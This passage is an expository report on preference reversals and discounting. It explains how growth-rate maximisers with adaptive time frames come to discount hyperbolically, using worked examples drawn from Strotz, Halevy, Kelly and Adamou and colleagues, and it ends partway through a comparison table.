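# Preference reversal in growth-rate maximisers, and what time-inconsistent choices show about AI agents

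## Background: discounting, growth rates and two kinds of preference reversal

A preference reversal is a switch from preferring one payment to preferring another when neither payment has changed. Someone offered $100 in four weeks or $150 in five may decide to wait for the $150, but four weeks later, when the $100 is available immediately and the $150 is still a week away, take the $100 instead. Economists have mostly attributed this to impatience or weak self-control, but an agent that always picks the payment that makes its wealth grow fastest can switch in the same way. Does such an agent still switch if it plans for the long run? And when an AI agent makes time-inconsistent choices, are they evidence of a defect, a result of its objective, or neither?

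In the example, the $100 is the smaller-sooner option and the $150 is the larger-later one. Adamou, Berman and colleagues derived the reversal for growth maximisers in *Microfoundations of Discounting* (2020), and this report uses their names for the two spans of time in such a choice. The horizon, H, runs from the decision to the earlier payment. The delay, D, runs from the earlier payment to the later one. As the weeks pass, the horizon shrinks from four weeks to zero while the delay stays at one week.

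### Three discount functions

Discounting a payment means giving it less weight because it comes later. A discount function gives the factor that converts a later payment into the earlier payment the agent values equally. In the textbook formulas the earlier date is the present, so f(t) is the value today of $1 that arrives t periods from now. If the sooner payment is H periods away and the later one arrives D periods after it, the factor between them is f(H + D) / f(H). The agent waits if the larger-later payment times this factor exceeds the smaller-sooner one. Whether the agent's preference can reverse depends on whether this factor changes with H.

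Under exponential discounting, f(t) = δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1. The factor between the two payments is then δ^D, which does not depend on the horizon.

Under hyperbolic discounting, f(t) = 1 / (1 + kt), with k above zero. Delaying a reward from H to H + D then multiplies its discounted value by (1 + kH) / (1 + kH + kD). This factor rises towards 1 as the horizon H grows, so a week's wait lowers the value a lot if it starts now and hardly at all if it starts in a year. A more general version, (1 + αt)^(−γ/α), has a discount rate of γ / (1 + αt), which falls with distance, whereas the exponential function has a constant rate, log(1/δ). Psychologists derived curves of this family from experiments on animals.

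The quasi-hyperbolic function takes the values 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β also between 0 and 1. Every delayed reward is multiplied once by β, and discounting between later periods is exponential. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised this function in 1968 to describe altruism between generations. In 1997 Laibson used it to model conflict within one person in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*.

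The table illustrates the difference by giving the present value of each payment when the $100 is immediate and when it is four weeks away. The $150 always arrives one week after the $100. The quasi-hyperbolic row uses the parameters from Laibson's plot of the curve.

| Discount function (time in weeks) | $100 now or $150 in 1 week | $100 in 4 weeks or $150 in 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.6 | 100 against 90: takes $100 | 12.96 against 11.66: takes $100 |
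| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 100 against 75: takes $100 | 20 against 25: waits |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 100 against 89.10: takes $100 | 57.64 against 85.59: waits |

The exponential agent is impatient: it values $100 four weeks away at less than $13. But a longer horizon reduces its values for both payments by the same proportion, so the larger-later payment is always worth nine-tenths as much to it as the smaller-sooner one, and the agent never switches. The hyperbolic agent is indifferent at a horizon of exactly one week, prefers to wait at longer horizons, and takes the $100 at shorter ones.

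Strotz (1956) proved in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that only exponential discounting ensures that a consumer will keep to an earlier plan. The consumer spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and may revise the plan at any later date. The best plan equalises discounted marginal utility (what one more unit of consumption adds, after discounting) across all dates, so the proportional rate at which the discount function falls determines how planned consumption changes from one date to the next. When the consumer replans, every remaining date is closer, and the rate for that shorter distance applies. The new plan matches the old one, whatever the date of replanning, only if the rate is the same at every distance, which is true only of the exponential function. In Strotz's example, someone who in 1956 divides consumption between 1957 and 1958 will confirm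 the division in 1957 if the two years have kept the same relative importance.

The theorem concerns discounting by distance from the present. Strotz distinguished this from the weight a person gives to a calendar date. Someone may value champagne more on 26 September because that day is a birthday, and this extra value stays the same as the date approaches. So an agent could favour calendar dates in any pattern without ever going back on a plan.

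Under the quasi-hyperbolic function, preferences conflict because the discount factor between two future periods changes when the first one arrives. Today, the factor between next period and the one after it is δ. When next period arrives, the factor is βδ, so with β at 0.6 the later period has lost 40% of its relative weight. Laibson's consumer foresees this and so has a motive to put savings where a later self cannot quickly get at them.

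Constant discounting has since become a standard of rationality as well as a convenient formula. Paul Samuelson, who introduced the model in 1937, did not present it as such a standard. *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, by the philosopher Callender, recounts that Samuelson stressed how arbitrary the model's assumptions were, and that economists justified treating it as a norm by appealing to Strotz's theorem, since others can in principle exploit an agent that keeps undoing its own choices. Callender rejects the norm. One argument against it is that most of the evidence for "reversals" comes from people who answered every question on the same day.

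### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

The definitions in Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) resolve this. Each property links two judgements about a payment x and a payment y. In the table, t and t′ are any two dates, a and b are lengths of time, and "x matches y" means the agent is indifferent between them.

| Property | Judged at t, x at date t + a matches y at date t + b if and only if … |
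|---|---|
| Stationarity | judged at t, x at t′ + a matches y at t′ + b |
| Time invariance | judged at t′, x at t′ + a matches y at t′ + b |
| Time consistency | judged at t′, x at t + a matches y at t + b |

Stationarity means that moving both payments by the same length of time does not change the choice. A person with stationary preferences who takes $100 today over $150 next week will also, when asked today, take $100 in four weeks over $150 in five. Time invariance means that moving the payments and the decision date together does not change the choice. A person who takes the immediate $100 today will also take it if the same offer is made a month from now. Time consistency means that moving only the decision date does not change the choice. Someone who today prefers $150 in week 5 to $100 in week 4 will still prefer it when week 4 comes.

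Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose a person chooses today between $100 now and $150 next week, and also between $100 in week 4 and $150 in week 5. In week 4, when that $100 is immediate, the person makes the second choice again. Stationarity makes today's two answers agree. Time invariance makes today's first answer agree with the answer in week 4, and time consistency makes today's second answer agree with it. If any two of these agreements hold, all three answers are the same, so the third holds too. Halevy's proof uses the same argument with arbitrary dates.

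The definitions also separate two kinds of preference reversal. In a static reversal, the preferred option changes when both payments are delayed by the same amount and the decision date stays fixed. Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, gives the example of someone who prefers a 15-minute massage now to a 20-minute massage in an hour, but prefers the 20-minute massage if both are a week later. This breaks stationarity. In a dynamic reversal, the dated payments stay the same and the preferred option changes as time passes, which breaks time consistency. Only a dynamic reversal involves going back on an earlier preference. As Callender points out, the person in the massage example has expressed preferences about two different pairs of options at the same moment, and has not changed their mind about either.

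(Research on risk uses "preference reversal" for a different phenomenon, in which people choose one gamble over another and yet put a higher price on the one they turned down.)

Inferring a dynamic reversal from a static one requires time invariance. Preferences are time invariant when a discount function that depends only on distance from now is applied to money whose value does not depend on the date, so the hyperbolic agent in the first table reverses in both senses. Real choosers need not have time-invariant preferences. Halevy describes a student who at first does not quite trust the experimenter. The student takes $100 now over $150 next week, but prefers $150 in week 5 to $100 in week 4, reasoning that if the experimenter is still paying out in week 4, one more week will be safe. If the student's trust has grown by week 4 as expected, the student still prefers to wait, so there is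 a static reversal but no dynamic one. Conversely, a student who is willing to wait in both of today's questions may find in week 4 that the rent is due and take the cash, which the first day's answers would not have predicted. In Halevy's experiments, about half of the subjects with inconsistent choices had stationary preferences.

In *Time consistency and stationarity*, Schwarz points out that a preference for a reward on one date can depend on what happens on neighbouring dates. Suppose you like an occasional glass of wine, but not two days running. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so you want wine today. You also know that you will have wine in nine days, so you do not want it in ten. This violates stationarity. When day 10 arrives, you still do not want wine that day, so time consistency holds. Invariance fails because you had wine the day before day 10 but not the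 day before today. Halevy states that the definitions impose no separability, that is, no assumption that the value of one dated reward is independent of what comes before and after it. Schwarz argues that they impose it tacitly, since they compare "x at this date" with "y at that date" without specifying what happens on other dates. Similarly, an agent whose ranking depends on its current wealth can give different answers at two dates because its wealth has changed, and an observer who records only the two payments will see a reversal.

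### Growth rates, ergodicity and the Kelly criterion

A growth rate is the speed at which wealth grows, and the right way to measure it depends on the process. When income does not depend on wealth already held, as with wages, growth is additive and the rate is the change in wealth divided by the time it took, such as $5,000 a year. When gains are proportional to wealth, as with invested savings, growth is multiplicative and the rate is the change in the logarithm of wealth divided by the time, such as 5% a year. Adamou and colleagues insist on matching the measure to the process because the wrong measure gives a rate that changes over time even when growth is steady. For example, savings that earn 5% every year grow by more dollars each year.

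Choosing by growth rate is best known from gambling. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2026) treats as canonical the example of a fair coin that adds 50% to the stake on heads and removes 40% of it on tails. A player who stakes everything each round multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance, an expected gain of 5% a round. But over a long run heads and tails come up about equally often, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a player who began with $100 has an expected wealth of about $13,150, but the median player has 52 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and the average is high because a few players win enormous amounts.

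A process is ergodic if its average over time for one individual equals its average over many individuals. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) defines this formally as the mean over N separate runs at a single moment equalling the mean over T successive moments of a single run, as N and T each grow without bound. The dollar gains in the coin game don't meet this condition, but changes in the logarithm of wealth do, because in every round they are ln 1.5 or ln 0.6 with equal chance, whatever has happened before. Their average is about −0.053 a round, both across many players and over many rounds for one player.

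The player can do better by staking only a fraction F of current wealth each round. The long-run growth rate per round is then

½ [ln(1 + 0.5F) + ln(1 − 0.4F)] = ½ ln(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²).

The growth rate's derivative is zero where 0.1 − 0.4F = 0, so the best stake is F = 0.25, a quarter of wealth, as Baumann and colleagues show. At that stake, wealth grows about 0.6% a round, and the median player turns $100 into about $186 over 100 rounds. At F = 0.5 growth is zero, and any larger stake loses money in the long run, even though every extra dollar staked raises the expected value.

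This rule is the Kelly criterion, which Kelly (1956) derived in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* for a gambler who gets tips over an unreliable wire and bets at even money. If a tip is right with probability q, staking everything maximises expected capital, but a gambler who keeps doing so goes broke with probability one. The growth-maximising stake is 2q − 1 of capital, or 20% if the tips are right six times in ten. Kelly was explicit that this had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. The rule uses the logarithm of capital because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it. A gambler who may bet only one dollar a week and may not reinvest the winnings should maximise expected value instead.

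Researchers disagree about how far growth should serve as a general standard. Peters and Adamou hold that an expected value means little to an individual who will live through only one path, unless the quantity is ergodic. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory ranks probability distributions, often for a single decision, and needs no assumption about any process in time. They also construct a case in which choosing the higher growth rate is a bad decision. A gambler starts with $10,000 and plays three rounds. In each round, process A always divides wealth by 1,000, while process B multiplies it by ten with a probability of 99.99% and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000. B ends at $10 million more than 999 times in 1,000, yet A has the higher average growth rate because B's rare loss is so large. The example is extreme,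 but it shows a real limit of the growth standard, which Kelly had partly conceded. If the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on what being broke or rich is worth to the gambler.

Kelly's result concerns risk, whereas the discounting result applies growth maximisation to riskless payments. In the problem that Adamou and colleagues pose, the agent knows both amounts and both dates for certain and picks the payment that gives its wealth the higher growth rate. Because nothing is random, wealth can follow only one path after each choice, so the average over individuals and the average over time cannot differ, and the dispute about ergodicity does not arise. The agent still maximises growth, and the growth rate must still match the process by which wealth grows. Depending on that process and on the period over which the agent computes the rate, the resulting discounting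 may be exponential, hyperbolic or of another form.

The argument for the criterion is also different. Adamou and colleagues observe that of two equal payments, the later one means slower growth, and that slower growth, if sustained, leaves a person poorer. Kelly's gambler faces the same kind of bet repeatedly, so a faster growth rate is bound to leave him richer eventually. A single choice between two dated payments doesn't guarantee this, because whether the faster rate lasts depends on what the agent can do with the time after being paid.

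## How maximising growth produces four kinds of discounting

How an agent's growth rate should be computed depends on what the agent can do with its money once it has it, and Adamou and colleagues make this an explicit part of the problem. In their riskless choice, the agent can take a smaller-sooner payment Δx_a after the horizon H or a larger-later payment Δx_b after H + D. It takes whichever makes its wealth grow faster.

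This rule does not include discounting. A discount function appears only when an observer works out which ratio of earlier to later payment, Δx_a / Δx_b, would make the two growth rates equal. From here on, the example is again a choice between $100 and $150, but with a delay of one month instead of one week.

### Two facts missing from the choice

The growth rate depends not only on the amounts and dates but also, among other things, on how wealth grows when neither payment is involved. Peters' general method, in *What's a growth rate, really?*, is to find the function of wealth that rises at a constant speed and measure that speed. For additive and multiplicative growth, this gives the two measures already described. If wealth grows as the square of time, the function is the square root of wealth. Each kind of growth leads to its own kind of discounting, so the four cases below, which use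 only additive and multiplicative growth, are not a complete list.

The other missing fact is the period over which to compute the rate. Adamou and colleagues explain this with two workers. The first, Denise, is a day labourer who picks one job from a job forum every evening for the next day. The jobs differ in pay and length, but all take less than a day. She is paid when she finishes, and she cannot do a second job that day. Whichever job she picks, she makes her next decision the following evening, so her time frame is fixed.

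Fiona is a freelancer whose projects take from a few days to many months. She works on one at a time, and clients pay her when she finishes. A shorter project frees her sooner for the next one, so her time frame is adaptive, meaning that her choice today sets the date of her next choice.

In both cases the growth rate should cover the time from one decision to the next. With a fixed time frame, this time is H + D for both options. With an adaptive one, it is H for the smaller-sooner payment and H + D for the larger-later one.

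### The fixed time frame: no discounting or exponential discounting

Suppose first that growth is additive, as it is for someone who lives on wages. Apart from the payment, the agent's wealth rises by a constant amount c per month, so the two growth rates are

Δx_a / (H + D) + c and Δx_b / (H + D) + c.

Averaged over five months, $100 paid in four months adds $20 a month to c, and $150 paid in five months adds $30. The agent chooses the larger payment at every horizon, so it does not discount. Strictly speaking, the discount function is undefined, because no larger payment at the later date leaves the agent indifferent.

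Denise would also be indifferent between two jobs with the same pay, one ending at noon and the other at five. The general rationale for discounting by growth rate was that the later of two equal payments means slower growth, but this is true only for an agent that can use the time between them, by investing the money or moving on to something else.

Multiplicative growth gives the agent a use for the money. Its savings x₀ grow continuously at a rate r, and it invests whatever it receives at the same rate. By the later date, the smaller-sooner payment has had D months to earn interest, so final wealth is

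x₀e^(r(H+D)) + Δx_a e^(rD) or x₀e^(r(H+D)) + Δx_b.

Each option's growth rate is the logarithm of final wealth over initial wealth, divided by H + D. The savings term and the divisor are the same for both options, and taking the logarithm doesn't change which is larger, so the choice depends only on whether Δx_a e^(rD) is larger than Δx_b. The two are equal when Δx_a / Δx_b = e^(−rD), which is exponential discounting at the interest rate. Neither initial wealth nor the horizon affects the choice.

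At 5% a month, the $100 grows to $105.13 by the time the $150 arrives, so the agent waits. It would take the $100 only if its savings grew at more than about 40.5% a month, and would then do so at every horizon.

### The adaptive time frame: hyperbolic and hybrid discounting

Fiona has wages but no investments, so her growth is additive and her two rates are

Δx_a / H + c and Δx_b / (H + D) + c.

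When the $100 is four months away, it brings in $25 a month and the $150 brings in $30, so she prefers to wait. When it is one month away, it brings in $100 a month against $75, and she prefers the $100. The rates are equal at the horizon

H = D Δx_a / (Δx_b − Δx_a),

which for these amounts is 1 × 100 / 50 = 2 months. Setting the two rates equal also gives the discount function, H / (H + D), or 1 / (1 + D/H). This is a hyperbola in the delay.

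Fiona's discount function is closely related to the hyperbolic function 1 / (1 + kt) that psychologists fit to choices. For payments of $100 and $150, an agent with the hyperbolic function switches at H = 2D − 1/k. As k increases, this point approaches 2D, where Fiona switches. She is therefore the limiting case of the psychologists' discounter, and values each payment in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time until it arrives. Psychologists treat the steepness of the curve as a trait of the person, but in Fiona's discount function the steepness is 1/H, which is determined by the choice she faces. Researchers have tested this prediction on people.

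Long before 2020, biologists knew that a rate maximiser discounts hyperbolically. Adamou and colleagues trace the idea to C. S. Holling's 1959 model of predation and credit the biologist Alex Kacelnik with a 1997 diagram of the reversal much like their own. They add multiplicative growth and the distinction between the two time frames.

Now give the freelancer savings that grow at rate r. Under an adaptive time frame, she measures each option up to its own payment date, and the growth rates become

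(1/H) ln[1 + Δx_a / (x₀e^(rH))] + r and (1/(H + D)) ln[1 + Δx_b / (x₀e^(r(H+D)))] + r.

No simple formula gives the switching point in general. But if the payments are small compared with her savings, ln(1 + ε) is close to ε, and x₀ cancels. The discount function is then approximately

e^(−rD) / (1 + D/H),

the product of the exponential and hyperbolic functions. The switch comes at

H = D Δx_a e^(rD) / (Δx_b − Δx_a e^(rD)).

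At 5% a month this is 105.13 / 44.87, or about 2.3 months. As the payments get closer, a freelancer with savings gives up on the $150 slightly earlier than Fiona does. The freelancer's savings grow by another 5% during the extra month, so the later payment adds proportionally less to them.

Adamou and colleagues describe this hybrid as close to hyperbolic for short delays and close to exponential for long ones. As the delay grows, the discount factor falls at a proportional rate of r + 1/(H + D) per month. The second term dominates when the payments are near and fades as the delay grows, leaving the constant rate r of an exponential discounter. The factor remains below the exponential one because it still includes the hyperbolic markdown from the earlier part of the delay.

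The table shows what the $150 is worth to each agent in money received on the day the $100 arrives, with growth at 5% a month in the multiplicative cases. The agent waits if the figure is above $100.

| Time frame and growth | Discount factor | H = 4 months | H = 2 months | H = 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, additive | none | $150: waits | $150: waits | $150: waits |
| Fixed, multiplicative | e^(−rD) | $142.68: waits | $142.68: waits | $142.68: waits |
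| Adaptive, additive | 1 / (1 + D/H) | $120: waits | $100: indifferent | $75: takes $100 |
| Adaptive, multiplicative (small payments) | e^(−rD) / (1 + D/H) | $114.15: waits | $95.12: takes $100 | $71.34: takes $100 |

None of these formulas has a parameter for patience. If Denise switched from day labour to freelancing, she would go from not discounting to discounting hyperbolically, even though she still wanted the same thing. Adamou and colleagues present this as a move from explaining discounting by people's psychology to explaining it by their circumstances.

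### Why only the adaptive time frame produces a reversal

As time passes, the gain from each payment stays the same, and only the number of months it is divided by changes. Fiona's gains are $100 and $150. For a freelancer with savings, each gain is the logarithm of the factor by which the payment will multiply her savings on the day it arrives. That factor is also constant, as long as her savings grow as expected.

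An agent with a fixed time frame divides both gains by the same number, so their order doesn't change. If the time frame is adaptive, the agent divides each gain by the wait for it, and the ratio between the two waits depends on the horizon. Four months before the first payment, Fiona divides the $150 by five and the $100 by four. She prefers the $150 because it is 1.5 times as large and takes only 1.25 times as long. One month before the first payment, the $150 takes twice as long as the $100, so she prefers the $100.

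The interest rate affects both when the switch happens and which pairs of payments can produce one. The freelancer with savings reverses if and only if Δx_b is greater than Δx_a e^(rD), and under the same condition an investor with a fixed time frame would wait at every horizon. If the later payment is too small to meet the condition, both take the earlier one, however far away it is.

The logarithm does not cause the reversal either. Fiona's preference reverses even though she doesn't use one, and an ordinary Kelly bettor with a fixed end date uses one without reversing. Suppose such a bettor wants the highest growth rate over the next six months and has savings that grow at 5% a month. The $100 would arrive in month 4 and grow to $110.52 by month 6. The $150 would arrive in month 5 and grow to $157.69. The bettor would get the same two figures on any day before the first payment, and so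 would still choose to wait. Because the bettor ranks plans by the expected logarithm of wealth on one fixed date, the approach of the payments cannot by itself change the ranking, though the results of risky bets along the way may.

Fiona's ranking depends only on the amounts and how far away they are. This makes her preferences time invariant in Halevy's sense, so she reverses both statically and dynamically. Her projects most naturally illustrate the static reversal. She prefers a one-month project for $100 to a two-month project for $150, but a five-month project for $150 to a four-month project for $100. A dynamic reversal requires that the payment dates stay fixed until she commits, and that she count only the remaining months each time she reconsiders.

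Adamou and colleagues deny that their agent is inconsistent. It always prefers the option with the highest growth rate, so in their view its fundamental preference never reverses. They attribute the switch between payments to "a change of circumstances and not of mind". Under Halevy's definition, which concerns the ranking of dated payments, the switch is still time-inconsistent. Whether growth justifies the switch depends on whether switching makes the agent richer in the long run.

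### The wealth effect

When the payments are not small, the freelancer's savings affect her choice. Adamou and colleagues give the example of $1,000 in one year or $2,500 in two years, with savings that grow at 3% a year. Someone who starts with $500 gets a growth rate of about 1.1 a year from the earlier payment and 0.9 from the later one, so she takes the $1,000. Someone who starts with $5,500 gets about 0.19 from the earlier payment and 0.21 from the later one, so she waits. The two growth rates are equal at a starting wealth of about $2,277.

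The agent's choice depends on how fast each payment multiplies its initial wealth. With $500 to start, the $1,000 roughly triples wealth in one year, while the $2,500 multiplies it by about six in two years. Tripling twice would multiply wealth by nine, so the earlier payment gives faster growth. With $5,500 to start, the earlier payment multiplies wealth by 1.21 in one year, equivalent to 1.47 over two, while the later payment multiplies it by 1.52, so the later payment gives faster growth. Both comparisons assume that a second year of equal growth would follow the earlier payment, although the agent has no such offer.

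As initial wealth approaches zero, the agent takes the earlier payment however large the later one is. As initial wealth becomes very large, the agent waits only if the later payment exceeds Δx_a e^(rD) (H + D)/H, which is $2,061 in this example. The payments matter only relative to wealth, so someone ten times as rich would make the same choice between payments ten times as large.

The same effect changes when an agent switches from preferring the $150 to preferring the earlier $100. At 5% a month, an agent with $10,000 switches when the $100 is 2.36 months away, close to the small-payment figure of 2.34. An agent with $1,000 switches at about 2.5 months, and one with $100 at about 3.4. Three months before the $100 payment, therefore, the agent with $100 already prefers that payment, while the agent with $1,000 still intends to wait for the $150.

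As support, Adamou and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Thomas Epper and colleagues found that people who discount less tend to be wealthier. The correlation fits the model, but it could also arise because patient people save more and so become richer.

### Choices at one date, and rates that assume repetition

The growth maximiser also satisfies the standard axioms of choice for riskless payments. Its preferences are complete because it can compare any two growth rates. Adamou and colleagues also prove that they are transitive: if the agent prefers b to a and c to b, it prefers c to a. With an adaptive time frame, a payment's growth rate doesn't depend on the alternative, so the agent ranks payments by a single number each. With a fixed time frame, the period runs to the later of the two payments and so differs from pair to pair, but it cancels out of every comparison.

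The proof considers three payments on one decision date and at one level of wealth. It guarantees that the agent will not prefer a to b, b to c and c to a on the same day, but it does not connect rankings made on different days. Fiona's preferences are transitive both four months and one month before the first payment, even though she changes her ranking of the $100 and the $150 between those dates.

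Adamou and colleagues caution that, with an adaptive time frame, the growth rate of the smaller-sooner payment goes to infinity as the horizon H approaches zero. If the $100 is a day away, Fiona would need about $3,100 to wait another month. If it is an hour away, she would need about $72,000. They trace this to a hidden assumption that the agent can sustain the growth rate for long enough to matter, in effect by repeating the same choice. Repeating a project that pays $100 after an hour would yield a fortune, but few people have an endless supply of such projects. The model therefore does not apply to immediate payments, which excludes the best-known examples of reversal, where the choice is between something now and something later.

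Time spent between opportunities removes the infinity. Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, analyse an agent that returns to the same choice again and again and spends some time elsewhere in between. If a reward r takes time t, and the agent spends time τ outside and earns R there, its overall rate is (r + R) / (t + τ). An immediate reward gives the same rate if it equals

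(r − tR/τ) / (1 + t/τ).

The denominator is hyperbolic, but with τ in place of the horizon, and the numerator subtracts what the agent could have earned elsewhere at a constant rate. Sutlief and colleagues therefore describe the apparent discounting as part hyperbolic and part linear. If Fiona spent an unpaid month looking for work between projects, her switching point would fall from two months to one. If she spent two months or more, she would choose the $150 at every horizon. Her reversal at two months thus depends on the next project being available as soon as she finishes the last.

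### Payments that may arrive at uncertain times

In do Nascimento (2019), in *Rational hyperbolic discounting*, a similar reversal comes from uncertainty about when payments arrive. If the agent knows only that a payment will come at some time within n periods, and treats every moment as equally likely, the chance that it comes in the first period is 1/n. The agent then imagines facing such payments repeatedly. If wealth is W, a payment of M multiplies it by 1 + M/W about once every n periods, which gives an average growth factor of (1 + M/W)^(1/n) per period. One apple in n days therefore competes with two apples in n + 1 days through

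(1 + M/W)^(1/n) against (1 + 2M/W)^(1/(n+1)).

When n = 1, the single apple is always the better choice. When n is large, the exponents are nearly equal, so the two apples are better. Taking logarithms turns this into the hybrid case with no interest on savings, because the exponent 1/n has the same effect as dividing by the horizon. But the two derivations reach the same inequality from incompatible premises. Do Nascimento excludes guaranteed payments from the analysis, whereas Adamou and colleagues object to adding risk to a problem defined as riskless.

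The account of discounting in do Nascimento also needs to assume that people cannot tell similar growth factors apart. If a payment worth 5% of wealth is due after one period, and one fifteen times as large is due after fifteen, their average growth factors per period are 1.05 and about 1.038. People who cannot distinguish these factors will be indifferent between the payments, so a family of discount functions, from exponential to hyperbolic, becomes acceptable to them. But the corresponding growth rates are 5% and about 3.8%, a considerable difference for an agent that cares about growth.

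As a test, do Nascimento compares a simulated agent with answers that the economist Richard Thaler collected in 1981. Instead of a $250 prize now, Thaler's respondents wanted a median of $300 after three months, $350 after a year and $500 after three years. The simulated agent's amounts are $270.83, $333.33 and $500. These lie on a straight line that passes through the respondents' three-year answer, so only the two shorter delays test the fit.

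*Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (Berman and Kirstein, 2021) applies the growth criterion of Adamou and colleagues to lotteries in which the amount is certain but the payment date is random. For example, $100 might arrive after either one month or three, with equal chance. Growth is additive, and the agent measures it up to the date of payment. One way to average is to take the mean of the two possible growth rates, $100 and $33.33 a month, which is $66.67 a month. The other is to average over time. An agent that plays the lottery repeatedly receives $100 every two months on average, so its wealth grows by $50 a month.

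Receiving $100 after exactly two months also brings in $50 a month. An agent that maximises its growth over many repetitions is therefore indifferent between the lottery and the fixed date, while one that maximises the mean rate prefers the lottery. The two agents differ because 1/t is convex, so the mean of 1/t is larger than 1 divided by the mean of t. Standard discounted-utility theory also predicts a preference for uncertain dates, and Berman and Kirstein show that maximising the mean rate is the same as applying that theory with the discount function 1/t.

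People do not clearly follow either rule. Berman and Kirstein re-examined an experiment by Patrick DeJarnette and colleagues in which 196 students chose between lotteries with the same amount and average date. Depending on the question, 37% to 73% preferred the less uncertain date. This preference was more common when the mean rate was much higher than the long-run rate, which is the opposite of what a maximiser of the mean rate would do. The result counts against the mean rate but only weakly supports the long-run rate, which predicts indifference and so does not explain the pattern. Berman and Kirstein accept this and propose experiments in which the two rules favour different options.

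Their extension also shows that growth maximisers satisfy fewer of the standard axioms when dates are random. The independence axiom requires that an agent that prefers one option to another still prefers it when each is mixed with the same third option. Berman and Kirstein find that an agent maximising its long-run rate can violate this axiom when the amounts differ. For example, such an agent prefers $100 in one month, a rate of $100 a month, to $300 in four months, a rate of $75 a month. If each option is replaced with a coin toss between that option and $10 in ten months, the preference reverses. Over many repetitions, the toss that includes the $100 averages $110 every eleven months, or $10 a month, while the toss that includes the $300 averages $310 every fourteen months, or about $22 a month.

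## Does the reversal survive long-run planning?

Fiona, the freelancer with wages and no savings, switches to the $100 three months into her wait for the $150. Her preferences are time invariant but not stationary, so her switch is inconsistent under Halevy's definitions. But Adamou and colleagues point out that she uses the same criterion throughout, which is faster growth.

Both descriptions are accurate. Someone who always takes the quickest route home will use the motorway on some days and back roads on others, without changing their mind. If Fiona is like this driver, then the horizon, like traffic, is a fact about the world that affects which option is best.

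However, a constant criterion is not enough to make an agent consistent. The psychologists' hyperbolic discounter always applies the same formula, preferring more discounted value to less, yet its choices are inconsistent over time. Fiona might be different because faster growth is supposed to make her richer, so the question is whether switching actually makes her richer.

### The rule for a repeated choice

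Adamou and colleagues do not calculate this, but the calculation is short. Suppose Fiona faces the same choice repeatedly. As soon as she receives one payment, she chooses between $100 after four months and $150 after five. Her wages are the same either way, so we can leave them out. If she always takes the $100, she earns $25 a month, and if she always waits for the $150, she earns $30. Over 20 months, she would receive either five payments of $100, totalling $500, or four payments of $150, totalling $600.

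In general, waiting earns more if Δx_b / (H + D) is greater than Δx_a / H, which is the same as

(Δx_b − Δx_a) / D > Δx_a / H.

The left side is what the extra time pays, here $50 for one month. The right side is the long-run rate from always taking the earlier payment, $25 a month. Comparing the $50 with the long-run rate from always waiting, $30 a month, gives the same answer. That rate is the average of four months at $25 and one month at $50. An average lies between its highest and lowest values, so if the extra month pays more than $25, it also pays more than the average.

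The optimal rule is therefore to take the larger-later payment if the extra money divided by the extra time exceeds the best long-run rate. Sutlief and colleagues derive the same rule for any agent that keeps returning to a choice, including one that does other things in between. They explain that the agent could spend the extra time earning at its long-run rate, so the larger payment has to add more than the agent would earn in that time.

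This rule does not depend on the remaining wait. Whether the $100 is three months or one day away, giving it up brings in $50 more but delays the next round by a month, which costs $30, so waiting is always worth a net $20.

### Re-evaluation in the middle of a round

Now suppose that Fiona reconsiders three months into the round and calculates both growth rates from that moment. The $100 works out to $100 a month and the alternative to $75, so she takes the $100. If she does this in every round, she earns $25 a month instead of $30, even though she always chooses the option with the higher growth rate by her calculation.

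Her calculation leaves out the three months she has already waited. She could earn $100 a month only if another $100 were always a month away, but after this payment the next one is four months away. If each round lasted one month, she would be right to take the $100, because waiting an extra month would add only $50, less than her long-run rate of $100 a month.

The loss can be much larger than $5 a month. Suppose the later payment is $1,000, so waiting earns $200 a month. If Fiona can change her mind until she is paid, she will still switch to the $100 when it is about three days away, and earn $25 a month. This example relies on very short horizons, and Adamou and colleagues warn that their model does not apply to them.

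Their own account of growth rates also counts against the switch, because it assumes the agent can keep repeating the choice. Fiona can repeat the choice she faces at the start of a round, but after each month-3 choice she has to wait three months for the next one.

A rule that counts the elapsed time avoids the mistake. Namboodiri, Mihalas and colleagues (2013), in *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time*, consider an agent that picks the option with the highest value of

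(R + r) / (T + t),

where r is the reward on offer, t is the wait for it, R is everything the agent has earned so far and T is all the time it has spent. Three months into her first round, Fiona would compare 100 / (3 + 1) with 150 / (3 + 2), and wait. As time passes, T grows by exactly as much as t shrinks, so the ranking cannot change during the wait. In one simulated environment, with one very good option and two poor ones, this rule earned more than ten times as much as exponential or hyperbolic discounting.

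Namboodiri and colleagues think animals cannot keep such a complete record, so they propose that animals count only a limited stretch of the past. This limit can bring the reversal back. Suppose Fiona counts only two months of past earnings, at her average of $30 a month. At the start of a round, the $100 gives (60 + 100) / (2 + 4), or about $27 a month, and the $150 gives $30. With one month to go, the $100 gives $53.33 and the $150 gives $52.50, so she switches to the $100. At the same average, she would need to count more than five months to be sure of never switching.

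A change in circumstances during a round can also justify a switch. Suppose that in month 3 a new client offers Fiona a one-month job for $60, which she can do only if she is free in the fifth month. Taking the $100 now leaves her with $160 by the end of the fifth month instead of $150. She has a reason to switch because the free month has become more valuable, whereas the passing of three months would not be a reason by itself.

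### When a static reversal is optimal

The table shows what Fiona earns per month in three environments. In the last one, she faces the four-month and one-month versions of the choice in turn.

| Time from the start of a round to the $100 | Always takes the $100 | Always waits for the $150 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $25 | $30 |
| 1 month | $100 | $75 |
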